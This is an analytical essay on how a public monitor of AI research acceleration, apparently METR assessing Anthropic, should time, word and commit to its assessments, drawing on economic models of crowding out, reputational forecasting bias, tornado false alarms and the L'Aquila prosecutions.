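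Triggers are also easier to reinterpret than dates. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anyone can see whether a report due on 1 March has appeared, and a fixed schedule protects the monitor from pressure over when to publish.

A monitor can combine scheduled and immediate publication. It could publish a full assessment every quarter, with the date of its newest evidence beside the headline figure, and issue an unscheduled announcement whenever its estimate crossed a level at which developers' decisions change (50% and 75% in the running example). It should send these announcements to everyone at the same time, and for falls in the estimate as well as rises. If it announced only rises, a developer that had slowed down could wait up to three months to learn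 that the danger had passed, and might be less willing to slow down the next time.

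## How official assessments reduce private investigation

When a monitor publishes frequently, others have less reason to investigate AI acceleration themselves. Academics, forecasters and journalists who would have investigated may decide that the monitor has already done the work. Economists call this crowding out. Each reader saves time and money, but the public may know less overall, and fewer people can tell when the monitor is wrong.

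### A model with ten investigators

The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. Let *a* be the precision of the monitor's public assessment and *b* the precision an investigator gets from its own inquiry. The investigator loses 1/(*a* + *b*) from the uncertainty that remains, and pays 0.01 for each unit of *b*:

total loss = 1/(*a* + *b*) + 0.01*b*

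One more unit of *b* reduces the first term by about 1/(*a* + *b*)². The investigator continues while this reduction exceeds 0.01, so it stops when *a* + *b* reaches 10. Each unit of improvement in the public assessment therefore reduces private work by one unit.

Now suppose that ten investigators work independently and somebody pools their findings with the monitor's. The pooled precision is *a* + 10*b*.

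| Monitor's precision | Each investigator's own precision | Each investigator's total loss | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |

Every investigator gains from a better public assessment, but the pooled precision falls because each unit of precision the monitor adds displaces ten units from private work. Above a precision of 10, the monitor is the only one still investigating, and its precision would have to reach 100 to make up for the lost private work. The monitor's mistakes also spread further. At *a* = 9, each investigator gives the monitor's figure 90% of the weight, so if the monitor overstates the acceleration factor by 0.5, all ten investigators' estimates will be about 0.45 too high.

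The harm from crowding out depends on how many people use the pooled estimate. If each user's loss is 1 divided by the pooled precision, the ideal precision for *n* users is 10√*n*. If only the ten investigators use the estimate, the ideal is about 32, so a precision of 100 would involve wasteful duplication and some crowding out would be welcome. If 100 people use it, the ideal is 100, and a fall to 64 does harm.

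*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) shows that people can use the information they have efficiently and still gather the wrong amount. In the example, each investigator weighs its evidence correctly but ignores what its findings are worth to others. Crowding out can do damage even when information is free. *Learning from Prices* (Amador and Weill, 2010) studies people who learn from market prices, which reflect what others privately know. A public release can make those prices less informative, and that loss can outweigh the value of the release itself. In its model, the best policy is to publish either everything or nothing.

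An earlier paper is more favorable to monitors. *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* (Colombo and Femminis, 2007) found that more precise public information raises welfare as long as its marginal cost is no higher than that of private information. This condition may hold for a monitor working inside a company, which can probably learn more per hour than ten outsiders guessing from product launches.

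### When investigators want to match one another

Developers deciding whether to slow down need to know what their rivals believe as well as how dangerous acceleration is. Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, found that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. A developer that expects its rivals to study METR's report therefore has more reason to study it and less reason to collect evidence its rivals won't see. People who gain by acting differently from others, such as investors who bet against the market, prefer to learn different things from everyone else.

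The example can include this motive. Suppose each investigator wants its estimate to match a mixture of the truth and the others' average, with a weight of *r* on the others. If it ignores its own effect on the average, it chooses

*b* = 10 − *a*/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, each unit of public precision displaces two units of private work. A negative *r* means that investigators want to differ from one another. The table compares the cases with the monitor's precision set at 4.

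| What investigators want | Each one's own precision | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|
| To be right and to differ from one another (*r* = −0.5) | 7.3 | 77 |
| Only to be right (*r* = 0) | 6 | 64 |
| To be right and to match one another (*r* = 0.5) | 2 | 24 |

*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) proves a more general version, in which the cost of information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. In this model, better public information reduces the total amount that people know if and only if their actions are strategic complements. Complete silence is still never the best policy, because people who are very uncertain spend too much on research. When the model is applied to firms deciding how much to invest, better public information can reduce total profits if complementarity is strong, although full disclosure is still best.

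A monitor should expect its assessments to crowd out the most private investigation when developers are deciding whether to slow down together, because each gains more from slowing if the other does too. Relying on the same figure helps two developers predict each other, but it also exposes them to the same mistake. If the monitor mistakenly put the chance of danger at only 5%, both would race, with little evidence of their own to make them hesitate.

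### A laboratory market and a forecasting website

*Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) tested crowding out in six sessions of a laboratory market, each with 16 to 20 participants, mostly students. Participants traded an asset whose uncertain payout averaged 200 units. Everyone got a free public signal about the payout, and the experimenters varied the signal's standard deviation between 1 and 90. Participants could also buy a private signal with a standard deviation of 40 for about 1% of the expected value of their assets.

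| Standard deviation of the public signal | Median share of traders who bought the private signal | Average error of the free information | Average error of the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69% | 44.1 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 53% | 22.0 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 19% | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8 | 9.7 |

Traders clearly bought less private information as the public signal improved, but the effect on prices is less certain. Crowding out was sharpest when the public signal's standard deviation fell from 30 to 10. Prices became less accurate over that range, even though the free information was much better. This loss of accuracy was not statistically significant across all six sessions. It became significant when the researchers left out the first session, but that is weaker evidence than a test on the full data. In the second session, traders who said they had been slow to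 understand the rules did much of the trading.

By contrast, Middeldorp's thesis, *Central bank transparency, private information*, compared real markets in 24 countries and found that forecasts of interest rates were more accurate where central banks were more transparent. Crowding out may still have happened there, but if so, the better public information more than made up for it. The theory behind the experiment allows for both outcomes. Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011) found that a central bank should withhold some of its information only when that information is of intermediate precision.

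Public estimates can also lead people to ignore what they already know. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran an experiment on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. In 2015 the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see Wall Street's consensus. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see both.

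The blind forecasts were individually worse, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. (A fair coin would do that well about 2% of the time.) An identity explains how both can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity of the forecasts

Suppose the true acceleration factor is 2. Three analysts working alone might estimate 1.4, 1.8 and 2.8, which average 2. If they first saw a published figure of 1.6, they might estimate 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8 instead. Each analyst's error would then be smaller than the average error when they worked alone, but the average of their estimates would be 1.63.

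Da and Huang also found that the site's most-viewed users pulled the final consensus towards their own forecasts, although they were no more accurate than other users. METR is similarly prominent among people who follow AI acceleration, so its errors could skew their estimates in the same way, even if it is better informed than they are.

### When publishing draws private work in

Public data can make private investigation cheaper. Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, studied how Landsat, NASA's satellite mapping programme, affected gold exploration. Landsat mapped some regions earlier than others, and clouds spoiled some of the images, so Nagaraj could compare places with and without usable maps. After a region was mapped, the rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled, and newcomers' share of the market rose from about 10% to 25%. The maps did not show where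 the gold was, so companies still had to look for it.

The same effect can be large in the ten-investigator example if outsiders have no access to the companies and pay 0.25 per unit of precision instead of 0.01. They then stop investigating once total precision reaches 2, so a modestly precise public verdict is enough to displace their work entirely.

| What the monitor publishes | Each investigator's own precision | Pooled precision |
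|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 20 |
| A verdict with a precision of 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Data that cut the cost to 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| The verdict and the data | 6 | 64 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because investigators who all use the same data will share any errors in it.

Even a promise of more information can encourage private investigation. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, asked 156 students in Guatemala and the United States to guess whether a jar was red or blue. A red jar had 60 red balls out of 100, and a blue jar had 60 blue balls out of 100. Students saw four draws from the jar for free, some before and some after they decided whether to buy more.

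When the draws so far made one colour 69% likely to be the right answer, students bought extra draws 34.5% of the time if no more free draws were coming and 53.5% of the time if two were. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue cannot change their best guess by buying one more ball. But for a student who has seen two reds and expects two more free draws, one purchased ball could decide the guess. When the evidence was evenly balanced, students bought less if they expected more free draws. The extra purchases in the 69% case did not make guesses more accurate.

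A monitor that announces the date of its next assessment may therefore encourage investigators who lean one way and discourage those who are undecided. In Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, demand for private information first rises and then falls as the quality of public information improves.

### Many estimates of AI acceleration, few sources of data

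Outside estimates of AI acceleration are less independent than they look, since several published in 2026 used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate or forecast | Main evidence | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Over eight months of progress in two* | Anthropic's index | Anthropic |
| Todd | Epoch's index of 37 benchmarks, Anthropic's index, the price of computing power | Epoch AI, Anthropic, the market |
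| METR, November assessment | Anthropic's index and internal records | Anthropic |
| dprkay's alternative fit | METR's chart of the same index | Anthropic, through METR |
| AI Futures Project's revised forecast | METR's figures, among other things | Partly Anthropic, through METR |

Suppose six such estimates are each typically off by 0.5, and 80% of the variance of their errors comes from the index they share. Their average will typically be off by 0.46, compared with 0.2 if their errors were independent, so the six give about as much information as 1.2 independent estimates. METR thought it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If they were, every estimate that relies on the index overstates the acceleration.

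Outsiders use Anthropic's index because they cannot see inside the company, so crowding out probably did not cause this dependence. METR's assessment seems to have attracted outside work so far, including dprkay's new fit and Cotra's reconstruction of how factors of 2 and 12 could both be right. But most of that work reinterpreted METR's evidence without adding to it.

Some evidence does come from elsewhere. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used METR's own tests of public models, and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is independent of Anthropic's index. Computing prices, which Todd used, are perhaps the most promising source, because no AI developer compiles them. If algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips, computing power should become more expensive, and Todd thought prices might be rising.

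A better monitor could also lead AI companies to volunteer less information. *Persuading Large Investors* (Alonso and Zachariadis, 2021) cites a model by Quigley and Walther in which banks voluntarily disclose less when a regulator's stress test becomes less noisy. If AI companies reacted the same way, a monitor that relied on voluntary disclosure would receive less information as its assessments improved.

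### How a monitor can keep others investigating

The simplest remedy is to release the data before the verdict. For example, Anthropic could publish dated index scores, and METR could publish its conclusion a month later. This reason for releasing data holds even if everybody trusts the monitor. The delay will not help much if investigators know that a precise verdict is coming and can wait for it. It helps more if they need an answer sooner or get credit for publishing first. The monitor should release several unrelated measures, so that an error in one does not mislead every outsider.

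A funder could also subsidize rival assessments. In the example, it would have to cover about half of the investigators' costs to keep them working as hard as they did without a monitor when the monitor's precision is 4, and 72% when it is 9. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that people have proposed subsidies for information in asset markets, but economists have hardly explored how such policies affect welfare.

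For AI, access is a bigger obstacle than money. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year of staff time, which a foundation or government could easily fund again. A second team would also need Anthropic's permission, as METR did. A law or agreement that gives a monitor access could require companies to admit a second team, with its own staff and methods. If the two teams did not talk until both had submitted their estimates, the difference between the estimates would show how much the verdict depended on judgement.

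The monitor can also collect other people's estimates before it publishes its own. This remedy has the best evidence. Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone in November 2015, and over the following year its consensus became more accurate relative to Wall Street's. A monitor could ask a dozen outside groups for sealed estimates of the same acceleration factor, then publish them alongside its own. It could let the groups revise theirs after seeing the others, but it should keep the originals. In the Estimize pilot, the average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 of 13 companies and less accurate for two.

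Sealing the estimates would stop the groups from copying one another, which experts may do partly to protect their reputations. The estimates would still not be independent if all the groups consulted the same index, so the monitor should ask each group what data it used.

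## How reputation distorts experts' reports

Experts may copy one another because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who want the labour market to think they are able. In the model, able managers tend to pick up the same facts, while less able ones respond to noise. If two managers disagree, observers suspect that at least one is responding to noise. A manager can avoid this suspicion by making the same investment as a colleague, even if that means ignoring substantial contrary evidence.

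These managers care only about looking competent and don't want to mislead anyone, whereas the sender in ordinary cheap talk distorts the message to get a particular response. A monitor could also distort its assessments to look competent, even if it had no opinion about whether developers should slow down.

### Why readers cannot fully believe an expert who wants to look well informed

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) starts with a simple case. An expert privately receives a signal, "danger" or "no danger", and reports one or the other. Readers later learn the truth and think better of the expert if the report was right. The expert therefore reports whichever answer is more likely to prove correct.

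Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time and the prior is 29%, as in the running example. An expert who receives the signal "danger" then puts the probability of danger at

0.29 × 0.7 / (0.29 × 0.7 + 0.71 × 0.3) = 49%

Since this is just below one half, the expert reports "no danger". An expert with the opposite signal would also report "no danger", so readers learn nothing from the report and stay at 29%. If they had seen the first expert's signal, they would have moved to 49%, well above the 30% at which society wants both developers to slow.

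Honest reporting is possible only if the prior lies between the signal's error rate and its success rate, which are 30% and 70% in this example. At a prior of 29%, a signal that was right 72% of the time would be just accurate enough. Reputation therefore distorts reports most when readers are already fairly sure of the answer, which is also when a surprising report would teach them the most.

The same arithmetic can produce herding. Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that herding requires able people's signals to be more closely correlated, but a comment by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the paper's model almost never needs this assumption. Suppose the prior is 40% and two experts report in turn, each with a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the first expert honestly reports "no danger", everyone's estimate falls to 22%. The second expert will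 then report "no danger" whatever their own signal, because even a signal of "danger" would only bring the estimate back to 40%, still below 50%. Readers see two experts agree, although the second report adds no information.

Evidence varies in strength, which makes honest reporting harder still. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, fully honest reporting is an equilibrium only in special cases. In the model from their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), an expert can credibly send at most two messages, which give the direction of the evidence but not its strength. A monitor that worries about its reputation may therefore end up with coarse levels even if it has no bias towards alarm.

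Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, participants reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain, but some results did not fit the theory.

The theory also assumes that readers eventually learn the truth. This is reasonable for a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, but much less so for a warning of danger, because if developers slow down in response, people may never find out whether the danger was real.

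### Shading a surprising finding, or exaggerating it

Suppose everyone expects an acceleration factor of 1.2, and the monitor's new evidence, taken alone, points to 2.0. If the evidence is as precise as the prior, the monitor's estimate should be the midpoint, 1.6.

Publishing 1.6 would be honest, but readers who knew how the monitor weighs evidence could infer that its evidence had pointed to 2.0. The monitor thinks the truth is probably nearer 1.6, so it expects evidence of 2.0 to look like a sizeable error later. It would look more competent if readers thought its evidence had pointed to 1.6, and they will think so if it publishes 1.4, the midpoint between 1.6 and its prior of 1.2. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that this kind of shading towards the prior is a forecaster's best response to an audience that expects honesty.

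Shading cannot last once readers correct for it, because the monitor then has a reason to shade further, and readers can no longer recover the evidence from the number. The monitor can still credibly report "faster than expected" or "slower than expected". If the standard deviation of the prior is 0.4, readers who hear "faster than expected" will estimate a factor of about 1.4, whether the monitor's evidence pointed to 1.3 or 2.0.

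A forecaster who wants to win a contest has a reason to give their own evidence more weight than it deserves. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, has run a twice-yearly survey in which the most accurate forecaster typically gets a write-up. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, many forecasters compete and only the closest wins. Most forecasts cluster around the prior, so someone who is right about an unusual outcome shares the prize with fewer rivals. When the prior and the evidence are equally precise, each forecaster therefore gives their own evidence a weight of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, instead of 50%.

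| What the forecaster wants | What readers expect | Report when the evidence points to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest error | Honesty | 1.6 |
| To look well informed | Honesty | 1.4 |
| To look well informed | Concern for reputation | "Faster than expected" (about 1.4) |
| To win a contest | Exaggeration | 1.7 |

Exaggeration does less harm than vagueness if readers understand how experts exaggerate, because they can work back from the reported 1.7 to 2.0. Readers who take 1.7 at face value will be misled.

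Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can help distinguish shading from exaggeration. If a forecast is honest, its error can't be predicted from the forecast itself. If a forecaster's high forecasts usually turn out too high, that suggests exaggeration, and if they usually turn out too low, that suggests shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of professional forecasters that found strong signs of exaggeration. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) also reports evidence that strategic incentives bias surveys of professional forecasters.

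Experience may also matter. Forecasters who do not know how good they are have reason to be cautious, but those who know they are good may exaggerate to show it. This is because better evidence justifies bolder forecasts. Older forecasters tend to stray further from the consensus. A new monitor might therefore be more likely than an established one to shade its findings toward the consensus.

### Avoiding what a biased adviser would say

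An unbiased adviser can also distort advice to avoid looking biased. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker thinks the adviser may favour one decision. If the adviser cares enough about appearing unbiased, the advice conveys no information.

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that the monitor is an alarmist that always announces "alert". Otherwise it is honest, knows whether there is danger, and has so far told the truth. If developers initially put the chance of danger at 29%, an alert raises it to 67%, but it also raises the chance that the monitor is an alarmist from 20% to 46%. Now suppose the monitor issues an alert about a new development, also with a 29% initial chance of danger, before anyone learns whether the first alert was right. Developers will put the chance of danger from the new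 development at only 47%, and they will race even if they are sure their rivals will slow.

If the honest monitor had announced "normal" the first time, developers would have concluded that it was not an alarmist and fully believed its next alert. It may therefore hide a real danger now so that they will listen later. Proving the alert right would not remove this temptation, because an alarmist would have issued the same alert, so developers' suspicion that the monitor is an alarmist would only return to 20%. But once developers realise that an honest monitor might announce "normal" for this reason, the message no longer reassures them.

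A monitor whose staff had long warned about AI might avoid an alarming conclusion for fear of seeming biased. One that relied on AI companies for access might instead avoid a reassuring conclusion, because an evaluator under the companies' influence would reach the same one.

### False alarms and tornado warnings

Crying wolf is a different problem because it concerns how listeners respond to false alarms, not what experts choose to report. Tornado warnings provide the most data on this. About three quarters of those issued in the US are false alarms, and the rate varies by location.

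*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. When the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but these figures do not show directly that people were ignoring the warnings.

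For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they did during 17 weather events, within weeks of each event. Where a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower. But most residents thought false alarms were rare, and their impressions did not correlate with the actual rate, so it is unclear how false alarms would have changed their behaviour. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

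*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Respondents estimated their local false alarm rate at 39% on average, but the actual average for their counties was almost 90%. The actual rate did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. After a false alarm, 44% expected to be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. People may not behave as they say they will, so this result does not cancel out the casualty figures.

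Other studies' findings fall in between. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less and said they were less likely to respond to a future warning. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which 354 participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. False alarms made them moderately less willing to follow advice. Overall, false alarms probably reduce the response to warnings, though by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

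Trying to avoid false alarms can mean missing more tornadoes and giving shorter notice of others. The weather service seems to have tried harder to avoid false alarms from 2012. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that the share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16. When there was an advance warning, the average notice fell from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes over 2012–16. Forecasters were waiting for stronger evidence and had not become less skilled. Simmons defended the change in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, although the 2009 study had concluded that accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse, would not reduce casualties.

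Giving probabilities may reduce the problem. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the forecast more when the warning gave a probability than when it showed only an area on a map.

An AI monitor would issue far fewer alerts than a weather service, so each false one might do more damage. In the running example, a two-level alert puts the danger at 53%, so 47% of alerts will be false even if the monitor makes no mistakes. Two consecutive alerts will both be false more than a fifth of the time. The monitor should publish these figures before its first alert, because publishing them afterwards will sound like an excuse.

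### The L'Aquila prosecutions

In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a government commission of experts met there to discuss the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists reject. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people.

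In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors argued that the group had assessed the risk superficially and offered false reassurance, and that some residents had therefore stayed indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, though the prosecutors had not accused the seven of failing to predict one. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

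Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, got into trouble for the opposite reason. He claimed to predict earthquakes from radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. Shortly before the disaster, the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm after he wrongly warned of an earthquake in a nearby town.

The penalties for the two kinds of error affect when a monitor will speak. If a false alarm costs its staff *F* and a missed danger costs them *M*, they do best to issue an alert when the probability of danger is above

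*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Society's threshold of 30% implies that a missed danger is 2.3 times as bad for society as an unnecessary slowdown. If both errors were equally bad for the staff's careers, their threshold would be 50%, and they would stay silent when they assessed the probability of danger at 35%. If the risk of prison made a missed danger more than 19 times as bad for them as a false alarm, they would issue an alert even at 5%, and developers would learn nothing from it.

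Either imbalance is possible for AI. After a disaster, victims would ask who had failed to warn them, as they did in L'Aquila. But if developers slow down and nothing happens, critics can call the alert false, and the monitor may be unable to prove them wrong. L'Aquila also suggests that a monitor should word its lowest level carefully. "We have not found evidence of danger" is much safer than "there is no danger" for both the public and the people who sign the report.

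### Warnings and forecasts about AI

Critics already hold old warnings against AI companies. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as an example of crying wolf. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse does not show that the caution was unreasonable, but OpenAI had not attached a probability to its warning, so nobody can say how wrong it was, if at all.

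Evaluators have another reason to be careful, because an AI company can stop giving them access. METR acknowledged this risk but still criticised Anthropic's redactions and disputed the company's public statement about its threshold. Outsiders cannot know, however, whether METR softened anything or decided not to pursue a question.

Many forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, underestimated the acceleration of 2026, and Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Shading forecasts towards the consensus would produce errors like these, but so would honest forecasting. In the earlier example, an honest forecaster whose evidence correctly pointed to 2.0 would still have published 1.6. Forecasters outside Anthropic also lacked the data on unreleased models. We cannot infer anyone's motives from one error per forecaster, and errors about the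 same surprise are not independent evidence of a common bias.

METR's public report shows no obvious sign that the team shaded its estimate down towards its earlier expectations. The team had expected less acceleration, but its headline figure was slightly above its main statistical estimate. The redacted evidence might have justified an even higher figure.

### Remedies

A monitor could have its experts' forecasts scored. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters report honestly if their evaluators commit in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. For probabilities, a common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes that an event has a 35% chance expects a penalty of 0.2275 for reporting 35% and 0.25 for reporting 20%.

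Scoring works only for questions that have an answer. A panel can score forecasts of an index value next June, but probably not the claim that acceleration has become dangerous. It should also not give a prize to the member with the best score, because a contest would reward exaggeration.

Anonymity removes much of experts' reason to protect their reputations, and economists have run anonymous forecasting surveys since 1946. But Gemmi and Valchev's finding suggests that leaving out names may not be enough, because the best-known survey of professional forecasters is already anonymous. Anonymous experts also get no public credit for careful work.

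Published dissents show readers that a panel disagreed, which a negotiated text can hide. But a named dissent is risky for experts who fear being wrong alone and attractive to those who enjoy standing out, so published dissents may be more extreme than the disagreement within the panel. Asking each dissenter for a probability and the evidence behind it would make exaggeration easier to spot.

Members cannot copy one another if they write their reports before seeing anyone else's, as in the Estimize experiments. But they may still shade their reports towards the prior, because they all already know what the field expects.

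A panel could combine these remedies. Each member would first submit a sealed estimate of the probability of danger, and forecasts of several measures that the panel can check within a year. Staff would publish all the estimates without names and score the checkable forecasts privately. The members would then meet, agree on a combined estimate and attach any dissents. The panel could reappoint members based on their average scores over several years, so that one memorable success or failure would not decide who stays.

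## Rules that commit a monitor to publish what it finds

Sealed estimates keep a panel's members from copying one another, but they do not stop an official from holding back the result or having it rewritten. The designed announcement rules in the running example assumed that nobody could do either. Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk model assumed that no rule binds the sender. Real monitors fall somewhere between these two cases.

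### When developers suspect interference

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) treats commitment as a probability. In its main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75%, invests nothing if it thinks the chance is below 25%, and invests half the large amount otherwise. The bank follows its announced method with probability χ. Otherwise the head of state chooses the message, and the firm cannot tell which has happened.

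| Chance that the bank is independent | Leader's best report | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right 75% of the time | 1.5 |
| 67% (two thirds) | Always right | 1.33 |
| Just below two thirds | None that helps | 1 |

If the chance that the bank is independent is two thirds, a favourable report leaves the firm exactly 75% sure that the economy is good. If the chance is any lower, even a perfect method cannot get the firm to 75%, and the leader loses all the influence the report gave. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a sudden loss occurs for some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender can gain from persuasion. It rarely occurs right at full credibility, so a monitor that is almost certainly independent can usually lose a little credibility without a sudden loss of influence.

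In the running example, the margin is small. Suppose someone with power over the monitor wants developers to slow down regardless of the evidence, and sometimes makes the monitor issue its most alarming message. The table is for a developer that is sure its rival will slow down.

| Chance that nobody interferes | Slows under the two-level alert | Society's gain | Slows under exact percentages | Society's gain |
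|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 11.5 | 20% | 10.0 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 10.9 | 24% | 9.5 |
| 93% | 0% | 0 | 25.6% | 9.2 |
| 80% | 0% | 0 | 36% | 7.8 |
| 77% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The alert stops working once the chance of interference passes 6.7%, because the developer's posterior after an alert drops below 50%. Exact percentages keep working until the chance passes 22%, so a monitor that developers do not fully trust should publish more detail. The developer may even be better off with a less independent monitor. It gains 4.1 points from exact percentages with a 7% chance of interference, compared with 1.5 from a fully independent monitor's alert. The firm in Lipnowski and colleagues' paper also benefits, since its profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when the bank's independence falls to two thirds.

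Exact percentages are much more fragile if each developer expects the other to race. Each then needs a posterior of 75%, and a 2.2% chance of interference is enough to make an announcement of "80%" useless.

Pressure to say "normal" does less damage than pressure to issue an alert. If the person interfering always makes the monitor say "normal", an alert still means 53%, because nobody has a reason to fake one. With a 20% chance of interference, the developer slows 40% of the time instead of 50%, and society's gain falls from 11.5 to 9.2. A monitor that depends on AI companies probably faces this kind of pressure. It may issue too few warnings, but developers have little reason to doubt the ones it issues.

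Even a little commitment can help a monitor. Lipnowski and colleagues cite work by Min showing that in Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the sender and the receiver both strictly gain if the sender can commit with any positive probability.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people understand any of this. A sender wanted a receiver to guess "red" every time, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. The chance of red was one third. Each round had three stages:

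1. The sender publicly chose a plan for which message to send in each case.
2. The sender learned the colour and could secretly revise the plan.
3. The receiver saw the original plan and one message, then guessed.

The message had a 20%, 80% or 100% chance of coming from the original plan, depending on the treatment. Senders could lie in half the main treatments and could only withhold the truth in the other half. The theory predicts the following correlations between the true colour and a rational receiver's guess, where 1 means the receiver learns everything.

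| Chance that the original plan applies | Sender can lie | Sender can only withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A sender's commitment to a disclosure rule should help the receiver if the sender can lie, but should hurt the receiver if the sender can only withhold information, because the sender can commit to withholding some bad news.

Fréchette and colleagues found both effects. Receivers also paid more attention to the original plan when it was more likely to apply. But with full commitment, receivers learned more when senders could not lie, although the theory predicts no difference. Some senders apparently behaved as if they had no commitment, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. These senders revealed too much when they could only withhold and too little when they could lie.

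The subjects were not running a public body, and a real monitor would have lawyers and years of practice. Still, the result is a reason to combine a binding rule with evidence that outsiders can check, since the evidence can compensate if the monitor's staff use the rule badly. The result also suggests that committing to a bad rule may be worse than making no commitment. For example, a company could bind its evaluator to silence about some results as firmly as a statute could bind it to publish them.

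### What outsiders can check

Developers usually cannot watch a monitor apply its rule and may see only how often it issues each message. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) calls a rule credible if the sender cannot gain by switching messages between cases while keeping the overall frequency of each message the same. Suppose the two-level monitor has promised to issue alerts about half the time and cares only about how often developers slow down. It gains nothing by moving an alert from an 80% result to a 5% result, so developers who trust the frequency of alerts can also trust the rule.

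Quarterly announcements make that check very slow. A monitor that always issues an alert will soon look suspicious, but if it issues alerts 60% of the time instead of 50%, it would take about 100 announcements, or 25 years, to distinguish the excess clearly from chance.

A record of accuracy could also make a monitor credible. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender whose only reason to be honest today is to keep a good public record. If the record shows every past success and failure, keeping the sender honest often requires damaging punishments, such as periods when readers stop listening. A record that shows only coarse summary statistics can avoid this damage. An AI monitor could keep such a record only for forecasts that readers can later check, such as forecasts of benchmark scores.

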